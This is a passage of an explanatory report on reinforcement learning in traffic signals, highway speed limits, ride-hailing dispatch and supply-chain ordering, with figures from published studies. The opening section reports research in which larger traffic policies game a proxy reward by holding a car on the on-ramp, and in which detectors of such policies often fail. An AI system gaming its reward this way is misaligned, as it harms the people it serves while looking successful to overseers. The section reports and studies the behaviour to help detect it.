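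The two measures can favor different policies. Suppose 20 highway cars and one merging car each have a kilometer to travel. If the car merges, the others drive at 25 meters per second and it drives at 20. If the policy holds it back, the others drive at 30 and the merging car takes ten minutes.

| | Average speed while the car merges or waits | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges | 24.8 m/s | 40 seconds |
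| Car waits on the ramp | 28.6 m/s | 60 seconds |

One stopped car barely lowers the average speed of 21 cars, because its own speed can't fall below zero, but its travel time keeps growing for as long as it waits.

Pan and colleagues varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. The switch from merging to blocking was abrupt: at a certain size, the proxy reward rose quickly and the true reward dropped. They tested four faulty rewards for traffic:

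| Fault in the traffic reward | True reward fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

They also tested five faulty rewards in a simulated epidemic, a video game and a simulation of insulin dosing. For five of the nine faulty rewards overall, larger networks earned a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt. In the traffic simulation, increasing a policy's capability by letting it choose its acceleration more precisely also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

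A developer who tests a small policy and then enlarges it could therefore get little warning that the true reward will fall. Checking whether the two rewards usually rise together would not be enough either, because they were positively correlated in most of the cases where the true reward fell, though not in the on-ramp case.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted policy. They tested 23 policies on the on-ramp task, seven of them bad. Two detectors that averaged the differences in behavior ranked a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one only 53 and 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A detector based on the range of the differences reached 71 percent. The two averaging detectors reached 89 percent on another traffic task, where several lanes narrowed to one, but none of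 the three detectors worked well on every task.

The researchers chose these faults deliberately, so the results don't show how often real traffic rewards have them. An engineer watching the ramp would notice the stationary cars, but the fault would be harder to notice if the cars waited where nobody measured traffic. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

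### Traffic signals

Conventional traffic signals follow a preset plan (fixed-time), respond to vehicles that pass a detector (actuated), or keep adjusting their timing to demand (adaptive). An RL controller typically observes the traffic at a junction, chooses which direction gets a green light or for how long, and loses reward when vehicles wait.

Simulated gains are often large. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the learned controller cut delay at medium traffic levels by 46.3 percent compared with fixed-time signals and by 34.4 percent compared with actuated ones. These figures imply that actuated signals alone cut delay by about 18 percent compared with fixed-time signals. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) criticizes researchers for often using fixed-time signals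 as the comparison when adaptive control is the prevailing practice. A city that already has adaptive signals can't tell from such a comparison whether RL would improve them.

Several differences between simulators and streets can reduce these gains:

- **Measurements.** A simulator can report every queue exactly and immediately, while real detectors are slow and inaccurate. A policy may then give a green light to a queue that has already cleared.
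- **Drivers and weather.** Real drivers vary more than simulated ones, and rain or a heavy truck changes how fast a queue clears.
- **Signal hardware.** Many American controllers arrange eight traffic movements in a fixed structure that prevents conflicting greens. A policy trained to switch freely between directions may request a sequence that the controller can't carry out.
- **Demand.** A sports event or a closed road can bring traffic that never occurred in training.

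Mistakes also accumulate at a junction because cars that miss one green light are still waiting at the next one. If 600 cars an hour arrive on one approach and the signal clears 540, the queue grows by 60 cars in an hour, or about 400 meters. On a short city block, the queue would reach the previous junction well before the hour was up and block cars there too.

*Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) lists unexpected demand and unfamiliar road networks as the main obstacles to practical use. It tests controllers by the range of traffic demand they can handle, which is more informative than average delay at one demand level. *Sim2Signal* (2026) provides benchmarks for moving from simulation to real signals.

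### Speed limits on Interstate 24

RL has also set highway speed limits in regular service. On March 8, 2024, a learned policy took over the variable speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Every 30 seconds, it chooses a limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour at each of 67 points along the road, mainly to warn drivers of slow traffic ahead (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*).

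All 67 controllers use the same policy, which the team trained in a simulator with only eight of them. Each receives measurements from nearby radar sensors and the limit chosen by the next controller down the road. Four rules restrict what the signs can show:

1. A limit may be at most 10 miles per hour above the next one down the road. The program removes all other options before the policy chooses.
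2. If the policy picks 30, or picks 70 in dense traffic, a correction brings the sign closer to the actual speed of the traffic.
3. No sign may exceed the local maximum.
4. A single sign may not show a higher limit than both its neighbors. A sequence of 30, 60 and 50 becomes 30, 50 and 50.

Before the launch, the policy ran for more than two months on live traffic data without controlling the signs. New versions go through about a month of similar testing.

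Zhang and colleagues report that up to 98 percent of the policy's decisions reached the road unchanged in the first six months. The figure is lower at busy times and for the full set of signs:

| Decisions that the corrections left unchanged | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All signs, whole day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, whole day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

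The figures for all signs are lower mainly because training assumed the same maximum speed limit at every sign, while six signs in each direction have a lower maximum. Even without those signs, the corrections changed 13.5 percent of eastbound decisions at peak hours. The policy needed the most correction when the road was busiest, but most of these changes brought the limit closer to the actual traffic speed, so they don't show that the policy's choices were dangerous.

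The policy warned drivers better than the rule-based algorithm it replaced. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the signs showed the minimum limit before 88.6 percent of encounters with traffic slower than 30 miles per hour. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the old algorithm would have done so before 74.4 percent. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6 and 1.7 percent.

These results came from roadside cameras that track individual vehicles. When the researchers evaluated the policy with the radar data it used to make decisions, its success rate appeared to be 98.0 percent. The radar data average speeds over time and across lanes, so both the policy and the evaluation can miss short slowdowns. Using the camera data as the policy's input raised the true success rate to 94.0 percent, so better measurements could improve the system without retraining.

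The effect on crashes is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues report a 26 percent lower crash rate, comparing the year before the variable limits began in June 2023 with the year after. The old algorithm ran the signs for most of the second year, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The 26 percent also appears to be the sum of a 14 percent fall and a 12 percent rise. Crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month at times and places where the signs showed or would have shown a reduced limit, and rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month elsewhere. Total crashes hardly changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6 percent.

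### One hundred cars in the morning rush

An earlier experiment on the same highway tried to smooth traffic using cars within it. When one driver brakes in dense traffic, those behind often brake harder, creating a stop-and-go wave that travels back along the road. A car that leaves a larger gap can slow down gently and weaken the wave for everyone behind it.

In the week of November 14, 2022, a research group called CIRCLES put about 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour. The test ran for five days with more than 150 trained drivers, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). The group tested some controllers based on mathematical models and others that used AI.

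*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes the RL controller and the earlier versions that failed. The first version's reward only penalized fuel use and acceleration, so in simulation its cars crashed to avoid further penalties. The second version earned a point for every time step and lost reward for leaving gaps that were too small or too large, but its cars still crashed. The crashes stopped in the third version, which looked further ahead and also counted the fuel used by 24 human-driven cars behind it. That version always kept the largest gap allowed, so the fourth added a small penalty for large gaps.

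These early versions controlled acceleration directly, with two overrides. A car accelerated if it fell too far behind, and it braked if the gap shrank below

$$h_{\min} = 6\left[v\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)+1-v_{\text{lead}}\right],$$

where $v$ is its own speed and $v_{\text{lead}}$ is the speed of the car in front, both in meters per second. The formula deliberately overstates the car's own speed. Without this margin, two cars traveling at the same speed could be a meter apart without triggering the brakes. With it, the minimum gap at 30 meters per second is 30 meters. Training also penalized the policy for triggering the overrides, so that it would not come to rely on them.

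The version on the highway had much less control. It could only set the maximum speed and choose one of three following distances on the car's built-in cruise control. The manufacturer's system still did the braking. This weakened the policy's influence on traffic, but it kept the car's normal safety functions and allowed the use of nearly 100 cars instead of a few. The policy did not receive the distance to the car in front, and its information about traffic further ahead was about three minutes old.

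In simulation, the deployed controller improved fuel economy by 23 percent across all the cars. An earlier version improved it by 12.67 percent on one recorded stretch of traffic, with 10 automated cars among 200. Jang and colleagues report that their policies could also dampen large traffic waves on the real highway, but neither percentage measures that effect. To isolate the RL cars' influence there, a comparison has to account for the other controllers that ran that week and for changes in traffic from one morning to the next.

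### How a learned value matches drivers to riders

Ride-hailing companies combine RL with a much older method. Every few seconds, the company collects all waiting riders and available drivers and gives each possible pair a weight. A conventional algorithm then finds the assignment with the highest total weight:

$$\max_{a}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,a_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i a_{ij}\le 1 \ \text{ and } \ \sum_j a_{ij}\le 1.$$

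Here $a_{ij}$ is 1 if rider $i$ gets driver $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the two limits prevent anyone from being matched twice. RL affects only the weights, so a wrong estimate can produce a poor match but can't violate these limits.

Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain how Lyft calculates the weights. A value function $V(s)$ estimates how much an available driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. The weight of a match is

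$$w = r + (1-p)\big(\gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\big),$$

where $r$ is the expected fare, $p$ the probability of a cancellation, $d$ the length of the trip, $s$ the driver's present situation and $s'$ the situation at the destination.

Suppose a driver is downtown, where $V$ is \$60. One rider offers a \$20 trip to a quiet suburb, where $V$ is \$30. Another offers a \$12 trip to the airport, where $V$ is \$55. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, the suburban trip has a weight of $20+30-60=-10$ and the airport trip has a weight of $12+55-60=7$. The system therefore chooses the airport trip, even though its fare is lower.

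Lyft and DiDi both update these values continuously from current trips, so the policy keeps changing while it is in use. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes how DiDi limits the influence of unreliable values. As the day goes on and the system sees more trips, it shifts weight from fares to learned values. In one city's settings, the share of the weight given to learned values rose from 57 percent at the start of the day to 99 percent at the end. The system also averages recent fares so that a temporary promotion doesn't distort the values.

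### Switching a whole city back and forth

Testing a new dispatch policy on half the riders gives misleading results because both halves share the same drivers. If the new policy moves drivers to the right neighborhoods, riders under the old policy benefit too, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. If the new policy takes the best drivers, riders under the old one get worse service, which increases the difference.

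A *switchback experiment* avoids this by switching the entire city between the two policies from one time window to the next and comparing each policy's average results. Lyft randomly chose the policy for one window, used the other in the next, and reversed the order the following week so that each policy ran at the same hours on the same weekdays.

The remaining difficulty is that drivers stay where the previous policy sent them. Lyft found that most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so it needed windows of more than four hours and discarded the data around each change. DiDi used three-hour windows. Suppose an effect builds up steadily over two and a half hours after the new policy starts and fades at the same rate after it stops. In three-hour windows, the effect would average 58 percent of its full size under the new policy and 42 percent under the old one, so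 the measured difference would be only about 17 percent of the full effect. This calculation applies only to effects that depend on moving drivers around, whether harmful or beneficial.

### DiDi's five cities

DiDi's switchback experiment ran for two weeks in five cities and compared a limited version of the RL system with a conventional algorithm that ignored future trips.

| City | Requests | Driver income | Share of requests completed |
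|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4,456,166 | +1.977% | +0.260% |
| II | 6,075,712 | +1.255% | +0.680% |
| IV | 1,036,612 | +0.279% | +0.453% |
| V | 469,739 | −0.739% | −0.822% |
| VI | 189,366 | +0.145% | −1.102% |
| Average, weighted by requests | | +1.342% | +0.422% |

The average gives cities I and II 86 percent of the weight. If every city counted equally, the gain in driver income would be about 0.6 percent, and the completion rate would fall by about 0.1 percent. The weighted average correctly measures the total effect on the company's riders and drivers, but it is a poor guide for a manager deciding whether to use the policy in a small city.

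Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that small cities have too few drivers and riders for planning ahead to help. With so little choice, sending the nearest driver already works well. The losses could also be due to chance, which readers can't rule out because the published table gives no margins of error. Two weeks contain at most 112 three-hour windows per city, and one rainstorm or concert affects every trip in a window, so hundreds of thousands of requests provide far fewer independent observations.

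DiDi fully deployed the system in one large city in late December 2021. By comparing that city with 36 others, Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues estimated an improvement of about 5.3 percent in a mix of measures that they do not specify exactly. This comparison is weaker evidence than the switchback experiment.

### Lyft's rollout

Lyft began work on its system in early 2020, tested it for weeks in most of its markets, and introduced it everywhere in 2021. During the tests, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 percent. Rider cancellations fell by 3 percent, and five-star ratings rose by 1 percent. Lyft used internal models to estimate the added revenue at more than \$30 million a year.

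Azagirre and colleagues still write that "it is hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself". Several of their choices made the algorithm easier to check. They considered a deep neural network too opaque for the value function of such an important system, so they built each value as a weighted sum of simpler ones, such as those for a district or a time of day. Staff can map the values and see whether they make sense. In Miami, the values rose above the previous week's around New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and came back down a few days later.

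The team also used realistic simulators, tuned the system's settings, and required it to handle the heaviest loads reliably. Even so, an early version recommended poor matches in a nontrivial number of cases. It left out some details of the business, such as cancellations, drivers who switch to another rider on the way, and new matches for drivers who still have a passenger in the car.

Other teams' work also caused trouble. A system that learns from everything around it can react to a new price or driver bonus, and its reaction can affect other parts of the company, so Lyft had to coordinate many teams before the launch. The month of switching the policy on and off was also a precaution, because Lyft measured the effect on real riders and drivers before committing to the change.

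### Who can lose when the average improves?

The dispatch formula may disadvantage riders going to quiet neighborhoods. A trip to one leaves the driver in a place with a low value, so it gets a lower weight than an equally well-paid trip to a busy neighborhood. When drivers are scarce, these riders may wait longer. But a neighborhood with many requests and few drivers gets a high value, so the policy favors trips that bring drivers there. Azagirre and colleagues report that the policy did better both in dense regions and in small, sparse ones, which suggests that DiDi's losses in small cities are not inevitable. But they publish only network-wide figures, so readers can't tell whether any city or neighborhood did worse.

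Total driver income can likewise rise while some drivers earn less. If nine drivers each gain \$3 a day and the tenth loses \$13, the total rises by \$14. Only people who complete a ride can rate it, so ratings leave out riders who gave up waiting. Those riders are counted as cancellations, but people who stopped opening the app don't appear in either the ratings or the cancellations.

Companies could check for such losses by publishing waiting times and unfilled requests by neighborhood and hour, and changes in income for different groups of drivers. They should include the longest waits, since the average can improve while a few people wait much longer, as on the simulated on-ramp. Small groups need longer tests because they produce few trips in each time window. If a company compares many groups, some will appear to lose by chance, so it should repeat the test for those groups before concluding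 that the policy harmed them.

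## Why do learned ordering policies place senseless orders, and what made them usable in supply chains?

Learned ordering policies typically fail by making illogical decisions rather than dangerous ones. They buy more of a product that already fills the warehouse, or stop buying one that sells. In simulation, neural networks trained without any inventory rule have done both.

Amazon and Alibaba have nevertheless used learned policies to order real goods. Amazon trained its policy on replayed sales histories. In a randomized trial, the policy reduced stock by about 12 percent with no detectable change in revenue. Alibaba built a textbook ordering rule into its neural network and now uses the policy for all the products it manages on its Tmall platform. Alibaba's reported gains are smaller than Amazon's and rest on weaker comparisons.

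### Lead time and the base-stock rule

An order takes time to arrive, so a shop has to buy today for customers who will come weeks from now. This delay is the *lead time*, $L$. The state therefore includes the stock on hand, $I^0$, and every shipment on its way, with $I^1$ due next week, $I^2$ the week after, and so on. If customers want $d_t$ units this week, next week starts with

$$I^0_{t+1} = \max(I^0_t - d_t,\, 0) + I^1_t.$$

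The maximum appears because customers leave when they find an empty shelf. As before, each missed sale costs $b$ and each leftover unit costs $h$ per week.

The classic solution is the *base-stock rule*. The shop sets a target $S$ for everything on hand or inbound and orders the difference:

$$q = \max\big(S - (\text{on hand} + \text{inbound}),\, 0\big).$$

An order placed now arrives in $L$ weeks and has to last through that week, so the target covers $L+1$ weeks of demand. The standard target is the level that demand over those weeks stays below with probability $b/(b+h)$. With $b=4$ and $h=1$, that probability is 80 percent. Suppose the lead time is four weeks and weekly demand averages 20 units with a standard deviation of 10.6. Demand over five weeks then averages 100 units, and the target is about 120.

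The rule orders 50 units when 70 are on hand or inbound, and none when 150 are. A raw network that outputs the order directly has no such subtraction built in, so at 150 units it may order 40 more, bringing the total to 190, more than nine weeks of sales.

The rule is optimal in the simplest textbook model, where demand is steady, the lead time is fixed and customers wait for goods that are out of stock. But *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Amazon, cites surveys in which only 15 to 23 percent of customers were willing to delay a purchase. When customers leave instead of waiting, the standard target is too high, because later shipments never have to serve them. The best order then depends on when each inbound shipment will arrive, and the exact calculation soon becomes infeasible as lead times grow. This is where RL could improve on the rule.

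### Why a network may order more when the storeroom is full

Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, also from Amazon, compared learned policies with what theory requires of the best one. When unserved customers leave, the best order $q$ satisfies

$$-1 \le \frac{\partial q}{\partial I^{L-1}} \le \dots \le \frac{\partial q}{\partial I^{1}} \le \frac{\partial q}{\partial I^{0}} \le 0.$$

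An extra unit of stock should never raise the order and should lower it by at most one unit. A recently ordered unit should lower the order more than a unit on the shelf, which may be gone by the time the new order arrives.

In simulation, the learned policies earned 0.8 percent more than the base-stock rule at a lead time of two periods and 5.7 percent more at seven. But at some stock levels, they ordered more as stock increased. The stock levels that occurred in simulation clustered in a small range, where bad orders lowered the reward and training corrected them. Outside that range, training had not shaped the network's output, and senseless orders did not lower the score.

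A network that serves many products could also wrongly learn to order more of a product when its stock is larger. This is because a product that sells 10,000 units a week has both larger stocks and larger orders than one that sells 10, so the two rise together across products. Both Amazon and Alibaba rescale the inputs for each product, which should reduce this risk.

Errors at unusual stock levels go unnoticed until a shock moves stock to those levels. Maggiar and colleagues studied such shocks using real weekly sales from an Ecuadorian grocery chain. They trained policies on 2013 data that included no Christmas, then tested them on 30,000 product histories from January 2014 onward. That period included several Christmases and the April 2016 earthquake, which caused a large spike in demand.

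A typical policy ordered heavily after each demand spike had emptied the shelves, then returned to normal. But after the earthquake, one policy trained on 1,000 products entered a feedback loop. Its stock rose above any level in training, the network ordered more in response, and those orders raised the stock further. For one product, the policy's orders looked sensible up to about 300 units on hand and were essentially noise above that.

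The researchers repeated the training 200 times with different sets of 1,000 products. The median policy earned a reward of about 2,198, but the mean was about −735,000. A single policy with a reward of −147 million would be enough to produce that mean. A developer who trained only one policy would probably have got a good one and seen no sign of the danger.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the policy breaks one of the inequalities:

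$$R' = R - \lambda \sum_{g} \max(0,\, g)^2,$$

where $g$ is the size of each violation and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The collapses then disappeared from the averages, even with only 100 training products, and the typical policy performed at least as well as before. More data also helped. With 10,000 training products, the mean for policies without the penalty was a healthy 2,232. The penalty applies only at the stock levels that training visits, so good behavior elsewhere depends on the network extending the pattern.

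### A mixed record against simple rules

RL has to do more than avoid blunders to justify its use, because simple ordering rules take little effort to use and often perform very well. In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?*, Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues (2022) tested the RL algorithm A3C on six small problems for which they could calculate the best possible policy. In these problems, customers left if the item they wanted was out of stock, and orders took two to four periods to arrive.

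| Policy | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|
| Same order every period | 11.4 to 68.6% |
| Base-stock rule | 3.8 to 9.9% |
| A3C | 3.0 to 6.7% |
| Base-stock rule with a maximum order size | 0.2 to 1.5% |

RL beat the plain base-stock rule but lost to the same rule with a cap on orders. Tuning RL for these problems and a second set, in which the buyer could choose between a slow and a fast supplier, took about 3,000 training runs of roughly 24 processor-hours each, while finding the best settings for a simple rule takes seconds or minutes. Results were sensitive to the training settings, and some runs produced policies that never ordered anything or let stock grow without limit.

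The policy learned by A3C did best at long lead times. Average demand was 5 units per period. Ordering 5 every time built up large stocks, while ordering 4 lost a fifth of the sales. A3C alternated between 4 and 5 and beat all the rules in the comparison, though a manager might have mistaken the alternation for indecision. Gijsbrechts and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that mixes the two orders at random, and it performed as well as the network. The advantage came from demand being in small whole numbers and would shrink for products that sell in larger quantities.

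The published abstract claims success only for stationary problems, in which the pattern of demand doesn't change. Three years later, the same team reviewed the use of RL in real supply chains and described the results so far as "mixed" (Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues, 2025, *AI in Inventory Management*).

### Amazon's replay simulator

Madeka and colleagues built a simulator from Amazon's records. It uses a product's past demand, prices and purchase costs to calculate how much stock a new policy would have had each week. If customers wanted 60 units in a week when the real warehouse held 40, the simulator counts 60 sales for a policy that would have had 70 in stock.

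The team estimated missed sales from visits to each product's web page. Suppose 150 people viewed a product while it was in stock and bought 30 units, and another 50 viewed it after it had sold out. If the product usually sells one unit for every five views, the simulator adds 10 missed sales to the 30 actual sales and sets demand at 40.

The method assumes that the policy's orders would not have changed demand, prices, purchase costs or delivery times. Madeka and colleagues point out that a large retailer often has to match its competitors' prices whatever it has in stock. The assumption about demand is plausible when a policy changes the stock of one product only slightly. It is weaker if the retailer discounts surplus goods, or if customers stop looking for a product that is often out of stock.

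If the assumption holds, every recorded history can test every policy, without the importance ratios that ordinary logged data require. Madeka and colleagues prove how accurate such tests are. For $N$ independent products, $T$ weeks and $M$ candidate policies, every estimate of average total reward is within

$$T\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 80,000 products, a million candidates and 95 percent confidence, the error is at most about 1 percent of the full range of possible totals.

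The weak point is the assumption that products are independent. The 80,000 products in Amazon's data all went through the same two years, and a port closure or a pandemic affects thousands of products at once. Data on even a huge catalog may therefore contain only one example of such a shock, or none.

Because the simulator's arithmetic is known, the program can calculate how a small change in each network weight would have changed the total reward, and adjust the weights accordingly. This method, DirectBackprop, doesn't need a learned value function, so it avoids errors from inflated value estimates. The network outputs an order quantity, which the program scales by the product's recent demand. Madeka and colleagues avoided using a base-stock target because such targets are not optimal when lead times vary and unserved customers leave.

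In a replay of the last 19 weeks of data, the policy earned 79 percent of what a policy with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned. A standard base-stock-type rule earned 65 percent, and a version with a crude correction for lead times earned 74 percent. Two general-purpose RL algorithms, A3C and SAC, earned about 71 percent each, less than the corrected rule.

The replay left out minimum order sizes and assumed that suppliers always delivered the full order. Madeka and colleagues warn that such omissions could cancel a policy's advantage. For example, a policy that always buys too much looks wasteful in the replay but could do better in reality, because its extra stock covers short deliveries.

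Amazon therefore ran a real-world trial, randomly assigning 10,000 products to the learned policy or its existing system for 26 weeks. The learned policy reduced inventory by 12 percent, plus or minus 6 percentage points, and revenue did not differ significantly. This is the strongest published evidence for a learned ordering policy because the trial was randomized and compared the policy with the system in use. However, the results table gives no margin of error for revenue, so readers can't tell how large a loss the trial could have missed.

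The trial also shows that a network can work without a base-stock target. The later runaway orders came from policies trained with nearly the same method but on far fewer products.

### Alibaba's network chooses a target

Alibaba took the opposite approach in DeepStock. Instead of an order, Xie and colleagues have the network output a target stock level, $\mu$:

$$q = \max\big(\mu(I, x) - (\text{on hand} + \text{inbound}),\, 0\big).$$

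Here $I$ is the stock information and $x$ is everything else the network receives, such as the season, the supplier and upcoming promotions. Unlike the fixed target of 120 in the textbook rule, this target can rise before a promotion and fall afterwards. A second structure makes the output a weighted sum of five numbers: short-term and long-term past demand, short-term and long-term forecast demand, and a constant. The network sets the weights. The full version combines the two structures. The weighted sum is the target, and the program subtracts the stock from it.

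A network with either structure can still place a senseless order. It receives the stock level as an input, so with 150 units on hand or inbound it could raise its target from 120 to 190 and order 40. But it would have to learn to do this, whereas a raw network may do it until training corrects it. A firm that wants a guarantee also needs a separate limit on orders.

The structure also makes training easier. In experiments with artificial demand, the target form kept stock within a narrower range, so training covered each situation more often and the value estimates became accurate sooner. A network trained on a narrow range would normally be unprepared for very high stock, but here subtracting the stock from the target reduces the order as long as the target stays the same.

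Xie and colleagues then trained the policies on Alibaba's records for 50,000 products from July to September 2024 and tested them on 5,000 from February to April 2025. The *stockout rate* is the share of days that end with a product out of stock. The *turnover time* is the average stock divided by average daily sales, or roughly how long a unit waits before it sells. The table compares each version with the best one, DDPG using both structures. DDPG learns a value function, while the differentiable simulator is essentially Amazon's method. The last column uses Alibaba's weighting from training, which counts one percentage point of stockouts as much as two days of turnover.

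| Training method | Structure | Stockout rate | Turnover time | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | None | +10.10 points | +6.13 days | 13.2 |
| DDPG | Target level | +6.03 | +6.46 | 9.3 |
| DDPG | Weighted demand | +4.41 | −0.41 | 4.2 |
| Differentiable simulator | None | +2.10 | −1.25 | 1.5 |
| Differentiable simulator | Target level | +2.18 | −2.81 | 0.8 |
| Differentiable simulator | Weighted demand | +1.74 | +3.80 | 3.6 |
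| Differentiable simulator | Both | +1.91 | +0.23 | 2.0 |

Without structure, DDPG's share of out-of-stock days was 10.10 percentage points higher, and it held goods 6.13 days longer. This means it kept buying the wrong products or buying at the wrong time, because a policy that only ordered too much or too little would do worse on one measure and better on the other.

The differentiable simulator did almost as well without structure as with it, so the gap of 13.2 reflects DDPG's need for structure and doesn't show that every unstructured network orders that badly. Each version also had only ten rounds of tuning, at about a day per round, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have narrowed DDPG's gap. But that limit was realistic for Alibaba, which aims to retrain every six weeks and would have little use for a method that needs months of tuning.

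*A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* describes an ordering network at the retailer JD that was trained without RL, by learning to copy the orders that would have been best in hindsight. In a field experiment, it reduced both holding and stockout costs compared with JD's existing practice. Madeka and colleagues object that training on these orders leaves out uncertainty. If demand is equally likely to be 0 or 100, the best orders in hindsight are 0 and 100, and a network that learns to average the two will order 50. But if a missed sale costs four times as much as a leftover unit, ordering 100 is cheaper on average.

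### How much did Alibaba gain?

Alibaba introduced the structured policy in stages. In July 2024 it tried the policy on 10 percent of its imported products and compared the change in their results with the change for the other 90 percent. The stockout rate fell by 0.83 percent (apparently percentage points) and turnover time by 9.53 days.

The company had picked the pilot products because they were doing badly. Such products tend to recover under any policy. A product that is overstocked in June because a promotion failed will often have less stock by August because customers keep buying it. Comparing the pilot products with other products removes trends that affect all products, but not this recovery. Choosing the pilot products at random from those doing badly would have solved this problem.

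In April 2025 Alibaba extended the policy to all imported products and 87 percent of domestic ones. This left few products for comparison, so the company simulated how the old system would have performed that month, using actual delivery times. Compared with this simulation, the policy cut turnover time by one day for imported products and two for domestic ones, with no clear difference in stockouts. The reduction was largest for the best-selling domestic products, at 4.04 days, and smallest for the slowest sellers, at 0.64.

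These numbers compare a real result with a simulated one. If the simulator makes every policy look a day worse than it really is, the whole gain for imported goods disappears. Alibaba could check this by running the new policy through the same simulator and comparing the output with the real result. The gain for domestic goods is larger partly because the old system for those goods used a cruder search for the best order than the one for imported goods.

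Alibaba estimated that the change freed 350 million yuan of stock out of an assumed 5 billion, or 7 percent. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, puts this at about \$50 million and says it saves more than \$1.8 million a year in the cost of capital. The savings are small for a company of Alibaba's size, but the policy also replaced an earlier RL system that needed a separate model for each group of products.

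The third check compared July and August 2025 with the same months of 2024. Turnover time for imported products was 20 percent lower, and the company reported no noticeable rise in stockouts. Xie and colleagues chose these months because Tmall had no major promotions then, which makes the two years easier to compare. The check therefore omitted the periods when a bad policy would do the most damage. The 20 percent fall is also much larger than the 7 percent estimated for April, so other changes between the two summers may account for much of it. The comparison still suggests that the policy remained stable through several rounds of retraining.

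By October 2025 the policy controlled every combination of product and warehouse that Alibaba manages on Tmall, more than one million in total. Full adoption shows that the company trusts the policy, but it also leaves no products on the old system for comparison.

### Promotions, late shipments and short deliveries

A promotion is a shock that the company knows about in advance, so a policy can prepare for it if its inputs include the right information. When Maggiar and colleagues gave a policy the number of weeks until Christmas, it earned 0.62 percent more than a conventional system that first forecasts demand and then calculates an order. Over a longer test that included the earthquake, the advantage grew to 0.85 percent. The learned policy held less stock around Christmas in particular, because the conventional system planned only one week at a time and did not account for the cost of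 unsold goods in January. However, orders arrived immediately in this experiment, which removes much of the difficulty of a real shock.

Alibaba's retraining schedule could cause problems during rare promotions. The company trains on the most recent 90 days of data, so a policy trained in September has no example of the big November sales. The weighted-demand structure should help, since a forecast five times as high leads to a target about five times as high if the weights stay the same. But an error in the forecast then directly affects the order.

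DeepStock learns in a simulator where each product has a fixed lead time, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may hold too little stock if real delivery times vary widely. They accept this risk because they argue that a simple model makes training more effective. The April results support them for ordinary conditions, since those deliveries were real and their times varied. In the tests by Gijsbrechts and colleagues, A3C learned with random lead times and still beat the plain base-stock rule, but the capped rule beat A3C in all but one setting.

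Suppliers may also deliver late or send only part of an order. *Deep RL Dual Sourcing Inventory Management with Supply and Capacity Risk Awareness* (Liu, Liu and Eisenach) added both problems to Amazon's replay simulator, along with a choice between a cheap, slow source and a fast, expensive one. On a scale where a base-stock rule using only the fast source earns 100, RL earned 104.8 with the fast source alone and 121.5 with both. A simple rule that orders a constant amount from the slow source and tops up from the fast one earned 117.7. Most of the gain therefore came from having a second supplier, and RL added 3.8 points over the simple rule.

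The same researchers tried to keep total stock within the warehouse's capacity by charging the policy a price for space, which a second network predicted. The price cut the share of weeks in which stock exceeded the limit by more than 10 percent from 35.8 percent to 9.1 percent, and it lowered the reward by only 0.3 percent. The simulated limits were much tighter than a real company would accept, so real violations should be rarer. But the price only discourages overfilling, so a company would still need somewhere to put goods that don't fit. All of these results come from replayed data.

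### Several learning firms in one chain

An order that makes sense for one firm can cause trouble for its supplier. Small changes in what customers buy often turn into larger swings in what shops order, and still larger ones in what wholesalers order. This is the *bullwhip effect*, and the base-stock rule can produce it without any learning.

Suppose a shop and its wholesaler each set a target of five times last week's demand. Customers have been buying 20 units a week, and one week they buy 24. The shop's target rises from 100 to 120, so it orders 24 units to replace what it sold and 20 more to reach the new target, or 44 in all. The wholesaler treats 44 as the new level of demand. Its target rises from 100 to 220, and it orders

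$$44 + 120 = 164$$

units from the factory. If customers buy 24 again the next week, the shop orders 24, the wholesaler's target drops back to 120, and the factory receives no order at all. A 20 percent rise in sales has made the factory's orders jump from 20 to 164 and then fall to zero. Real firms average demand over longer periods, which makes the swings smaller. But the example shows that a rule that prevents senseless orders by one firm doesn't prevent senseless swings along the chain.

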